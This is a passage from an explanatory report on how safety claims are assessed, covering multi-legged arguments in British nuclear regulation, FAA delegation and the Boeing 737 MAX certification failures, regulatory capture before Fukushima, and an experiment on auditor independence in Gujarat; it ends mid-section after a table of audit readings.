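More of the same evidence cannot remove a doubt about what that evidence assumes. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, start from the 99% confidence that about 4,600 failure-free test demands give in a limit of 1 failure per 1,000, provided that the tests resemble real use. If an assessor is only 99% sure of that, the doubt could be as high as

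0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.0199

or about 2%, twice the original figure. Further tests of the same kind would shrink the first term but leave the second at 1%.

A second leg is supposed to reduce that remaining doubt. Suppose two legs each have a 5% chance of being unsound. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that both are unsound is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. But suppose both legs rely on the same assumption, such as that the list of faults the system must handle is complete, and that assumption has a 2% chance of being false. Both legs are unsound if it is false, so the chance that both are unsound is at least 2%.

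| Number of legs, each with a 5% chance of being unsound | Chance that all are unsound if their errors are unrelated | The same, if 2 of the 5 percentage points come from a shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 2.0% |

With the shared assumption, the second leg removes a little over half of the doubt and the third removes almost none. An assessor would do better to spend the effort on checking the assumption. (The reactor may still be safe when every leg is unsound, so these figures measure how far to trust the argument, not how likely an accident is.)

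In the TAGSI method for pressure vessels, Bullough and colleagues give each leg a score, called its "Worth", and add up the scores. A total above seven corresponds to a failure rate below 1 in 10 million per year. The method's weakness is that adding scores on this scale amounts to multiplying probabilities, which is valid only if the legs' errors are unrelated. Three legs that each supported a rate of just 1 in 250 per year would pass. *Building the UK ABWR*, on the safety case for a later reactor design, follows TAGSI's guidance and aims for "robust and independent legs". Flamanville shows how hard that independence is to achieve. ONR tells inspectors to judge each leg separately and then look for anything that could affect more than one.

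Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, used a simplified mathematical model of a protection system to study an argument with two legs. One leg is a series of tests without a failure, which depends on the "oracle", the means of deciding whether the system responded correctly to each test. The other leg is a proof that the program matches its specification. If the specification is wrong, the proof is of little use, and the oracle is more likely to be wrong too, because the same misunderstanding may have caused both errors.

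In one reasonably plausible example, adding the proof cut the assessor's doubt to a third of what it had been with testing alone, but adding an argument unrelated to the testing, with a 5% chance of being unsound, would have cut it to a twentieth.

Littlewood and Wright also found cases in which a second leg succeeded completely and still left the assessor less confident than before. This sounds impossible, but a simple calculation shows one way it could happen. Suppose the tests have gone so well that the only serious doubt left is a 10% chance that the specification is wrong. A correct specification includes all the awkward situations, so the program has only a 50% chance of passing the proof. A wrong one leaves some of them out, which makes the proof easier, and the chance of passing is 90%. The program passes. The chance that the specification is wrong is now

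(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.17

The successful proof raises the doubt about the specification from 10% to about 17%, because it was easier to obtain with a bad specification than with a good one.

Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether this happens when real experts judge real systems. It probably isn't common, since a proof usually also removes some doubt about the program itself. But the calculation suggests that any assessor who receives good news could usefully ask whether it would have been just as likely if the assumption behind it were false.

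Using different people does not guarantee independence either. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study of physicists' measurements of constants such as the speed of light. For more than a century, physicists around the world were overconfident about the accuracy of their results, despite checking one another's work.

The best remedy is to design the second leg around a known weakness in the first. If the proof depends on a formal specification, engineers who did not write the specification can work out the correct test results from the reactor's physical requirements. Bloomfield and Littlewood point out that two legs that cover each other's weaknesses could, in theory, give more confidence than two unrelated ones.

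### Judgement expressed as numbers

A figure such as 1 in 10 million mostly expresses what experienced engineers believe, although it looks like a measurement. ONR largely concedes this, saying that a safety case for a pressure vessel cannot formally prove such a low failure rate. ONR also acknowledges in its 2026 draft principles that engineers often cannot calculate a plausible rate at all. For software, a research report for ONR found a lack of guidance on how to produce realistic failure figures for a plant's overall risk model.

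The numbers are still useful. Strigini (2025) argues that writing out the probabilities behind a claim can show that it is outlandish, but that a more modest version could perhaps be supported with evidence that nobody has yet collected.

British regulators respond partly by limiting what an operator may claim.

| Item | Roughly the lowest failure rate that British guidance treats as credible |
|---|---|
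| Reactor pressure vessel | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million per year |
| Single pipe weld, for a complete break | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion per year |
| Computer-based safety system | 1 in 10,000 demands |

These limits also prevent people from overlooking a large total risk made up of many small ones. A plant with 1,000 critical welds, each with a 1 in 100 million chance of breaking per year, would average one break every 100,000 years. ONR therefore says that a safety case should not dismiss the possibility of failure for large numbers of welds.

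The limits are also matters of judgement. ONR describes the pressure vessel limit as a rule of thumb generally accepted in Britain for many years. *Safety and Assurance Cases* says the software limit was based on what was practical to test and made no allowance for doubt about the assumptions. An operator who claims exactly 1 in 10,000 may therefore still be claiming too much. The limits rule out the least believable claims, but operators still need evidence for any claim within them.

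The other response is to depend less on any one claim. If an operator cannot show that a protection system is reliable enough, ONR's draft allows it to use two different systems with a lower target for each. The operator must then show that the same design mistake could not disable both. Using different technology in each helps, but both systems may take their requirements from the same analysis of what can go wrong at the plant, so an inspector needs to examine that analysis too.

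A pressure vessel has no such backup. If the argument that the vessel will not burst is too weak, and nobody can find a practical way to strengthen it, ONR expects the operator to abandon that claim and work out what a burst would do on and off the site.

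## How aircraft makers' own staff certify for the regulator

In American aviation, employees of the manufacturer make many safety judgements about its aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), while the manufacturer pays their salaries. In Britain, the inspectors who make equivalent judgements about pressure vessels and protection software work for the state.

### Why the FAA delegates

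The FAA does not have enough people to check every part of every aircraft, so it delegates some of the work to people in the private sector. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, the US Transportation Secretary appointed the Special Committee to review the Federal Aviation Administration's Aircraft Certification Process. In its *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), the committee counted about 1,340 staff in the FAA's certification service and about 7,500 private-sector delegates. Delegation is older than the FAA. The government appointed private doctors to examine pilots in 1927, and the first engineering delegates came after a 1938 law.

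Delegates may also know current technology better than the FAA's own engineers, since somebody who designs flight controls every day is more up to date than somebody who left industry for government ten years ago. Delegates' routine findings, such as whether a bracket is strong enough, also leave FAA engineers more time for unfamiliar designs. But when a delegate knows more than the FAA's engineers, it is harder for them to notice when the delegate is wrong.

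An individual delegate may be an employee of the manufacturer or an outside consultant. Each has an FAA adviser who observes some of the work, reads the paperwork and rates the delegate's performance. Under Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the FAA authorises a whole unit inside the company. The company selected the unit's members under FAA guidelines, and the FAA supervised the unit mainly through audits. Boeing moved to this arrangement in 2009.

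The change weakened the link between the FAA and each engineer who acted for it. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members at the time of the MAX crashes. The FAA office that oversaw it had about 45 staff, or one for every 33 members, and could follow only a small part of the unit's work. The special committee reported that the unit had 1,399 members in January 2020, of whom 1,004 worked in engineering.

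Only the FAA, not a delegate, may grant an exemption, approve unproven technology, or write the "special conditions" that it imposes when its rules do not cover a novel feature. These limits work only if somebody recognises that a feature is novel.

### One system from plan to approval

Suppose a manufacturer fits an existing airliner with a new electronic system for raising the spoilers, which are panels on top of the wings. Raising them at touchdown cuts the wings' lift and presses the wheels onto the runway.

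The company first describes the change to the FAA, and the two agree on which rules apply. Unchanged parts of the aircraft can remain under the rules the FAA originally used to approve them. The new spoiler system must generally meet the latest rules, although the FAA can make exceptions where a newer rule would add little safety or be impractical to apply.

The company then submits a certification plan, which lists the analyses and tests it will use to show that the system meets each rule. The FAA decides which findings its own engineers will make and which it will delegate. It considers how much harm a mistake could do, how unusual the design is and how well the company has managed such work before. It might keep the safety assessment of the spoilers and delegate the findings on the wiring, then delegate more as it gains confidence. Much of the FAA's information about the risk comes from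 the company.

Next, the company's engineers list the ways the system could fail and classify each by its effect. If the spoilers do not rise on landing, the aircraft needs more runway, which might count as "major". If they rise just after take-off, the aircraft may crash, which is "catastrophic". The last column of the table shows how often a failure right at the limit would occur in a fleet of 350 aircraft, each flying eight hours a day.

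| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Average interval in the example fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or more work for the crew, possibly with injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 5 weeks |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, or a crew too busy to fly reliably; a few people may die | 1 in 10 million | 10 years |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | 1,000 years |

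The safety assessment must show that the design meets these limits. Engineers examine what happens when each component fails. They also draw fault trees, which trace an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose the spoilers rise only when two sensors both indicate that the aircraft is on the ground, and each sensor gives a false indication in one hour out of 10,000. If the errors are independent, both sensors will be wrong in one hour out of 100 million, which is ten times the limit for a catastrophic failure. Adding a third sensor would reduce this to one hour in a trillion, unless something such as ice can affect all three.

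Besides doing the arithmetic, the engineers must show that no single fault in the spoiler computer can raise the panels in flight. Under the FAA's current system-safety rule, in force since September 2024, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The rule also sets out all three classes of severity, whereas the older text had only two and left finer distinctions to guidance.

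It also covers failures that stay hidden. Suppose an aircraft has two switches, and one can stick in the "on the ground" position without anybody noticing until the next inspection. If that happens once in a million hours and inspections are 2,000 hours apart, the chance that the switch has stuck by the end of the interval is 1 in 500. The company must eliminate such a hidden failure if it practically can. If it cannot, and one more failure would then be catastrophic, the chance of the hidden failure may not exceed 1 in 1,000, so in this example the company would have to inspect twice as often. The second failure must also be no more likely than is allowed for a major failure.

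Once the company's engineers have shown that the system complies, an FAA engineer or a delegate acting for the FAA must agree. This agreement is called a finding of compliance. If the FAA has delegated the finding, one Boeing engineer may draw the fault tree and another may accept it for the government. FAA pilots also fly the aircraft. The company then signs a legal statement that the design meets every applicable rule, and a final board checks that nothing in the plan is outstanding. The FAA approves the design by issuing a type certificate. Each aircraft built then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly.

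Much of this depends on how each failure is classified. A failure rated catastrophic gets a detailed fault tree, duplicated sensors and close attention from the FAA, while one with a lower rating gets less of each. A company that underrates a failure therefore also reduces the scrutiny that might have revealed the mistake.

### Approved design organisations in Europe

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves the company as a design organisation, after checking its people and procedures, rather than appointing company staff to act on the agency's behalf. Verification engineers who did not produce the work check each document that shows compliance and sign it for the company. EASA then decides how much to examine itself. It considers how likely the company is to have missed a breach of the rules, given the novelty and complexity of the design and the company's record, and how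 much harm the breach could do. An approved organisation can approve minor changes without asking EASA. Both EASA and the FAA rely on company engineers for most of the checking. The European system makes it clearer whom those engineers represent, but both regulators have to choose what to examine based partly on what the company tells them.

### MCAS and the assumed pilot

The 737 MAX 8 was an update of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, which can cause a stall, MCAS automatically moved the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

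The FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air flight crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board, and on 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in Ethiopia, killing all 157. In both crashes, one faulty sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian Airlines flight.

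Boeing had classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". It assumed that pilots would notice the stabiliser moving, recognise a "runaway stabiliser", a fault they train for, and stop it in time. Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the outcome "catastrophic".

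One professional test pilot's slow response was direct evidence against the assumption that kept MCAS in the "major" class, though it does not show that most pilots would be slow. An assessor who knew about it would have had good reason to ask for more tests with ordinary airline crews. Four Boeing delegates knew about it, but the House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing had no legal duty to share the result.

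Boeing's simulator tests also made the fault easier to recognise than it was in service. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, which reviewed the tests in 2019, Boeing made the stabiliser move but did not reproduce the other effects of a failed sensor, which include shaking of the pilot's control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude. Boeing assumed that two pilots could work out what was happening and respond correctly without help. On the day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft developed the same fault with a different crew, who landed safely after a third pilot travelling in the cockpit identified the problem and told them which switches to use.

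### One sensor and a late change

The MAX had two of these sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. In 2015 a Boeing delegate asked whether this made the system vulnerable to a single sensor failure, but Boeing kept the design.

With a "major" rating, relying on one sensor could look acceptable, because a good sensor may well fail less than once in 100,000 hours. The mistake was in judging the effects of a sensor failure, though the estimate of how often the sensor failed may have been right. Indonesia's accident investigators also noted that, because of the rating, Boeing did not have to do the more rigorous failure analysis that a higher one would have required.

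Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development. The first version could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, and only in sharp manoeuvres at high speed. Flight tests showed that the aircraft also needed MCAS at low speed, and in March 2016 two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign. The new version could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time and no longer needed a second reading to confirm that the aircraft was manoeuvring sharply. Two activations could take the stabiliser close to the end of its travel, and MCAS could act again after the pilots had corrected it. Boeing concluded that the hazard rating did not need to change.

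Within hours of approving the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the flight crew manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. In January 2021 Boeing admitted, in an agreement with the US Justice Department, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot-training group about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one of the two, and a jury later acquitted him.

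By 2016, MCAS was more powerful and less limited than it had been. Pilots were the main protection against an unwanted activation, but most of them did not know the system existed. Leaving it out of the manual might have been defensible if it had still been weak and rarely used.

### What the reviewers did not connect

The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in June 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew about the redesign, but that key certification engineers and the officials who set training requirements did not. Anyone who combined the flight testers' knowledge with the old hazard rating and the missing page in the manual could have seen the danger without discovering anything new.

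The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of specialists from NASA, the FAA and nine other aviation authorities, reached a similar conclusion in October 2019. The panel found that Boeing had spread the information about MCAS over many documents, none of which evaluated it as a complete function, and that different groups at the FAA had each seen only part of it. With hindsight, but reasonably, the panel judged that FAA specialists would probably have demanded a closer look at such an unusual use of the stabiliser if they had fully understood MCAS.

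Boeing's description of MCAS also helped to determine who would examine it and how closely, because the FAA gives most attention to what is new. At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to the "speed trim" system, which already adjusted the stabiliser on older 737s. The minutes record a warning that emphasising a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A delegate agreed with the plan.

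The deep thin slice that British nuclear inspectors use might have exposed the problem. A reviewer could have asked for every test of the single claim that pilots would stop an unwanted activation. If Boeing had answered honestly, the reviewer would have seen the ten-second result. By checking the baseline, the reviewer would also have found that Boeing had classified the hazard for a much weaker version of MCAS.

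Keeping the work within the FAA might not have exposed the problems with MCAS. The FAA initially kept 58 of the 93 certification plans for the MAX, and it delegated approval of the flight controls, including MCAS, only after several years of its own review. Its engineers had the authority to ask about MCAS throughout that time, but they seem to have lacked the information that would have prompted the right questions.

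According to the inspector general, the FAA did not analyse MCAS in detail until after the first crash. In December 2018 it estimated internally that, without a fix, the MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA had already told pilots to use the runaway stabiliser procedure, in an instruction that did not mention MCAS. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing revised the software, again relying on pilots to recognise the fault in time.

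Analysts who later searched American flight data found no case of a runaway stabiliser on a MAX 8, so operating experience in the United States would have given no warning.

### The case for keeping delegation

The special committee criticized the system much less than the House staff did. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the certification process, that the process was effective, and that radical changes to delegation could make flying less safe. It did not think the FAA should have treated the MAX as a new aircraft. Every expert it asked said this would not have made the MAX safer, because the extra work would have gone into parts that had not changed. The FAA had amended the 737's type certificate 13 times, and the comparable Airbus family had 43 amendments.

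This fairly answers people who blame the crashes on the age of the 737's certificate, because MCAS was new and so fell within the scope of the review regardless of the certificate's age. The committee's finding that everyone followed the process is less reassuring. The House staff drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact, arguing that the rules need fixing if two aircraft of a compliant design can crash within five months.

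The committee did find gaps in those rules, which had not required anyone to test MCAS for combinations of mechanical failure and human error. Boeing and the FAA had made test flights with MCAS working and with it inoperative, but in both accidents it was active and acting on false information. The committee recommended testing combinations of failures with pilots like those who will fly the aircraft, and examining the combined effect of many small changes.

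Two of its arguments for the existing system are weak. One is that MCAS extended a speed trim system with 200 million flight hours of safe operation. During those hours, the software had much less power over the stabiliser. Even if the hours did apply to MCAS, the rule of three would support an upper limit on the failure rate of only about one in 67 million hours.

The committee also cites a fall in the death rate on American airlines, from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in 1996 to 0.6 in 2019. Two of the worst American crashes of the decade happened in 1996. The figures exclude both MAX crashes because they involved foreign airlines. The 2019 rate represents around six deaths among about a billion passengers.

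The committee's five members spent six months on what they called a collaborative review, and their instructions excluded any technical evaluation of the aircraft or Boeing's assumptions. The House staff worked for 18 months and obtained about 600,000 pages of records, including internal emails, though they wrote for one political party. The House staff's evidence is stronger on what Boeing's delegates knew and did not pass on. Neither group could compare American certification with a similar system that did not delegate, so neither could show whether delegation makes aircraft safer overall.

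### Pressure on delegates

A delegate who raises an objection may delay a project that their own managers want to finish. In November 2016, towards the end of the MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed its delegates. Of those who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Delegates who perceived pressure may not have given in to it, and those with complaints may have been more likely to respond. Still, the 29% figure suggests that Boeing's managers and the FAA were unlikely to hear about every case.

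Some delegates raised concerns inside the company. In 2016 one questioned how pilots would cope if MCAS activated repeatedly, and what a faulty sensor would do. Boeing did not properly address either concern, and the delegate did not take them to the FAA. Another delegate knew in 2017 and 2018 that Boeing was delivering aircraft whose alert for disagreeing sensors did not work, and did not tell the FAA either. The House committee acknowledges that not every failure to tell the FAA broke a rule.

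In August 2020 the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $1.25 million, or about 11 minutes of its revenue that year, for interfering with delegates at its 787 factory in South Carolina. Most of the proposed fine, about $1.07 million, concerned the period from November 2017 to July 2019. The FAA said that during this period delegates reported to managers who had no approved role in the unit, and that some delegates were pressured over inspections. The rest of the fine concerned an inspection in February 2020.

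FAA employees face pressure too. In a draft internal survey from February 2020, 49% of respondents believed safety concerns would not be addressed, 43% thought the FAA delegated too much, and 34% cited fear of retribution as a reason colleagues did not report problems. The House staff also describe cases where FAA managers overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected, including one about protecting the 787 from lightning. Moving work from delegates to the FAA would therefore not remove commercial pressure from the decisions.

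The reports continued after the crashes. In 2021 the FAA interviewed 32 members of Boeing's unit, and about a third described problems such as pressure or obstacles to speaking openly with the regulator. That December, the Senate Commerce Committee published the accounts of seven whistleblowers from the FAA and industry, and concluded that undue pressure on engineers and production staff was affecting certification. Whistleblowers come forward because they have something to report, so their accounts show what can happen but not how often it does.

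The most thorough evidence is the ODA Expert Panel's 2024 report, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, which draws on more than 250 interviews, seven surveys and over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. The panel made 27 findings and 53 recommendations. By then Boeing had reorganised the management of its ODA unit, which the panel thought had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. But managers could still retaliate when they set a delegate's salary or ranked staff for furlough. Members of the unit also doubted that Boeing's systems for reporting safety concerns would protect them.

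Decisions about pay and furlough can look routine, so a delegate who gets a poor pay rise after a year of raising objections may never learn why. Even the possibility of retaliation could discourage further objections.

### The 2020 reform law

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Several of its provisions address particular failures in the MAX case.

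A manufacturer must now give the FAA safety-critical information about its design, including any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. It can be penalized for knowingly withholding this information. The FAA may not delegate findings about critical design features until it has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will behave. If these rules had applied in 2016, Boeing would have had to describe the more powerful MCAS, and the FAA would have had to review the assumed pilot response before delegating findings about the flight controls.

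The law is also meant to protect delegates. The FAA now approves the members of a large manufacturer's unit and assigns them safety advisers from its own staff, which restores some of the direct contact that ODA had weakened. A supervisor who interferes with a member's work for the FAA breaks the law. Congress also required the 2024 panel and, as the special committee had recommended, told the FAA to make manufacturers adopt safety management systems, which are formal procedures for finding and controlling risks across a company. The FAA issued the rule in 2024, and the panel reported that year that Boeing employees found the company's existing system confusing.

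The disclosure rule is probably the most valuable change, because the FAA no longer has to guess that a hidden function exists. It helps less if the company itself has misunderstood what matters. For example, a team that wrongly believes pilots will respond in four seconds may disclose everything, and the FAA would still have to find the mistake.

After December 2022, the law barred the FAA from certifying a new airliner without a modern crew-alerting system, which shows pilots which warnings to deal with first. The 737 is Boeing's only airliner without one. Congress exempted the two MAX models still awaiting approval but required other improvements, including a better check on the sensors that had given MCAS false readings.

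### What the FAA took back and returned

When the MAX returned to service in late 2020, MCAS compared readings from both sensors, could act only once per event, and could no longer overpower the pilots. The FAA also took back some work it had previously left to Boeing.

| Date | FAA decision |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Stops Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX |
| 2022 | Does the same for the 787 because of production quality problems |
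| January 2024 | Limits 737 MAX production after a panel comes off an aircraft in flight |
| May 2025 | Renews Boeing's ODA for three years |
| September 2025 | Lets Boeing issue certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks |
| July 2026 | Lets Boeing issue all certificates for both models |
| August 2026 | Certifies the 737 MAX 7 |
| October 2026 | Certifies the 737 MAX 10 |

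The FAA's most visible sanction, issuing airworthiness certificates itself, did not address the cause of the crashes. These certificates confirm that an aircraft matches its approved design, and the flaw in MCAS was part of that design. An FAA inspector at the end of the production line would therefore have passed both aircraft that crashed. The sanction made more sense for the 787, whose problems arose in manufacturing.

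Before returning all of this authority to Boeing, the FAA compared Boeing's findings with its own on very similar products, a check that few assessors undergo. In September 2025, the FAA and Boeing began issuing the certificates in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). After eight months of data, the FAA (2026) reported that the two had found comparable production quality, and it let Boeing issue all the certificates from 20 July.

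The comparison has limits because Boeing knew that the FAA was watching, and Boeing's inspectors may become less strict now that the trial is over. Similar results could also mean that both groups missed the same defects. The FAA says its inspectors will now spend more time on earlier stages of production, where they can see work that later assembly hides. The monthly limit on 737 MAX production has also risen from 38 aircraft to 47 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

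Boeing's unit never lost its overall authorisation, so the reforms to design review depend on which work the FAA chooses, or is legally required, to keep for itself. For the MAX 7, the FAA (2026) performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew alerts, the areas in which the review of the MAX 8 had been weakest. It also required changes to the flight-control software, the alerts and the engine's anti-ice system, which could overheat and weaken the structure around the engine inlet. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the FAA's engineers examined the assumptions more closely this time.

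The closer review was slow. The MAX 7 took more than eight years to certify. Boeing expects to deliver the first MAX 10 in 2027, four years later than it forecast in 2020, and airlines are waiting for 1,555 MAX 10s, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). The FAA caused only part of the delay, since Boeing also had technical problems to solve.

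US Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy wants shorter certification reviews so that the United States does not fall behind China, according to *Duffy Calls for Faster Aircraft Certification* (Ryan, 2026). In June 2026 the FAA proposed to write its most frequent exemptions and special conditions into the standard rules for airliners and engines. Public comment closed on 24 September, and the FAA has not set a date for a final rule.

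The proposal would spare FAA engineers from repeating decisions they have made many times. It could also widen what delegates may do. Only the FAA can grant an exemption or write a special condition, but it can delegate a finding that a design meets an ordinary rule. So when a feature moves into the ordinary rules, the manufacturer's own staff may be able to approve it.

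## Who appoints, pays and protects the assessor

Whom an assessor depends on affects how freely they can object. A Boeing employee who certifies part of an aircraft for the FAA depends on Boeing for a salary. A railway assessor may depend on the company under review for the next contract. A British nuclear inspector does not depend on the operator, but works for a public body whose future depends on ministers.

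| | Railway independent safety assessor | British nuclear inspector | Member of a US manufacturer's ODA unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them? | The supplier or the customer | ONR | The manufacturer, with the FAA's approval |
| Who pays them? | Usually whoever appointed them | ONR, which charges operators for its work | The manufacturer |
| Who can remove them? | Usually whoever appointed them | ONR | The manufacturer can dismiss them, and the FAA can withdraw their authority |
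| What may they see? | All project documents | Whatever they need to judge the safety case, though they have time only for samples | The company's evidence for the findings they make |
| Can they stop the project? | No, but they can refuse to close a finding | ONR can withhold permission | They can refuse to make a finding, and the FAA can refuse the certificate |
| Who reads their report? | The project team and whoever accepts the system | The operator and the ONR inspector who decides on permission | The company and, for part of the work, the FAA |

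British operators help pay for their own inspections, but they can't choose the inspector or replace one who objects. Payment does more harm to an assessor's independence when the company that pays can also switch to another assessor.

It also matters who receives the assessor's report. In Hong Kong, the assessor's warnings about the signalling software went to MTR, which did not pass the latest ones on to the government.

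### Insiders and outsiders

An engineer who has spent five years on a flight-control system knows which tests went badly and which assumptions were guesses. That engineer also has a manager, a pay review and friends on the project, which can make it harder to object. An outsider has less to lose personally by objecting, but has to learn the design from documents the company supplies and may not know what to ask for.

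Some of Boeing's delegates on the 737 MAX knew that a test pilot had responded slowly, but the FAA's engineers, who were freer to demand more tests, apparently did not.

Outsiders do have some knowledge that insiders lack. Dallas points out that ONR's inspectors see the whole industry, so they can tell when one operator has fallen behind and can challenge groupthink inside an organisation. But Dallas warns that operators' deadlines put pressure on inspectors, who are required by the government's code for regulators to help businesses comply and grow.

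Working for the state is therefore only a partial protection. The state may want the project as much as the company does, and British governments have wanted new nuclear power stations for most of this century. BEIS's *Office for Nuclear Regulation* (2022), a government review, explains that ONR is by law a public corporation, which answers to Parliament through the Department for Work and Pensions, not through the department that promotes nuclear power. Ministers take no part in ONR's regulatory decisions and can't overrule its inspectors, but they can change the organisation itself because they are accountable for its performance and continued existence.

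### What Japan's regulator knew before Fukushima

Japan put its nuclear regulator inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi power station. The tsunami that followed rose about four metres above the ground at the reactor buildings and flooded most of the emergency generators. Without power to cool them, three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

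The Japanese parliament appointed an independent commission, which interviewed 1,167 people for *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012). The commission found that the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), and the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. They had also known since then that a tsunami higher than the official estimate could disable the seawater pumps and damage the reactor cores.

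NISA knew that TEPCO had done nothing about either risk but gave it no specific instructions. It kept no records of its discussions with TEPCO about the plant's tsunami defences and published nothing about them, so no outsider could have found out and complained. The official estimate of tsunami heights came from a method that the Japan Society of Civil Engineers had developed with improper involvement from the power companies. NISA adopted the method without checking whether it was valid.

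TEPCO cited a biased calculation to show that a large tsunami was unlikely, but it also argued, inconsistently, that such calculations were too uncertain to justify spending money on defences. An assessor who accepts both arguments can never require defences, because the operator can cite a low estimate as reassurance and dismiss a high one as unreliable.

Earthquake protection followed a similar course. Engineers had designed the plant in the 1960s for ground acceleration of 265 gal, or about 27% of gravity. After new guidelines came out in 2006, NISA told operators to reassess their plants. In 2008, TEPCO's interim report on one reactor used 600 gal but covered only the reactor building and seven of the many other items important to safety. NISA accepted it. The full reassessment was due in June 2009, but TEPCO moved its own deadline to January 2016, and NISA allowed the delay. By the time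 of the earthquake, TEPCO had not reinforced any of the three reactors that melted down, although its studies had shown that many reinforcements were necessary.

The clearest example concerns a complete loss of power, which happened in 2011. NISA had told the operators that they need not consider this possibility, because it was improbable and other safeguards existed. It then asked the operators to write the report justifying that conclusion. The commission had to use its legal powers to obtain the evidence, because NISA had failed to respond to several requests.

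The commission called this "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulator had come to serve the industry and in effect stopped overseeing it. It gave several reasons. NISA lacked expertise, so it depended on the companies for knowledge. Regulators and companies had both told the public that nuclear power was safe, so both stood to lose if a new requirement implied that existing reactors were unsafe. New rules could also have shut reactors down or helped opponents in court, and the companies lobbied against such rules through their trade association.

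The commission wrote angrily and with hindsight, and its chairman's claim that the disaster came from Japanese habits of obedience is hard to test. The evidence about NISA is more solid because it concerns what officials knew and did before the accident. *Lessons From Fukushima*, a comparison of four inquiries into the disaster, also supports it. The inquiries mostly agreed that regulatory oversight was weak, even though each body that set one up expected the others to be biased.

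No large tsunami struck for five years, so nothing contradicted NISA's judgement and the delay looked harmless. A regulator that had insisted on expensive defences could not have pointed to any damage they had prevented in that time.

The commission recommended a regulator that was independent of operators, politicians and the ministries promoting nuclear power. It also wanted the new body to keep and publish minutes of its meetings with them. Publishing these minutes may be as useful as the independence, because it is harder to let a deadline slip by six and a half years when outsiders can see the delay.

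### The Gujarat experiment

Fukushima shows that the arrangements around an assessor can fail badly, but one case can't show how much any particular rule about appointment or payment matters. The best evidence on that comes from pollution auditing. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

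Gujarat requires factories with high pollution potential to have a yearly audit, and each factory normally hires and pays its own auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and water, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while researchers estimated that a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently did not take all the measurements they reported.

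The researchers took all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions and randomly chose about half for a new system, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure the same pollutants again for a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically ten days later. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
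- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also checked a sample of factories under the old system, without affecting anyone's pay. The results for airborne particles show how the auditors had been cheating. Here, "just under the limit" means a reading between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum.

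| | Auditors' readings just under the limit | Backcheck readings just under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

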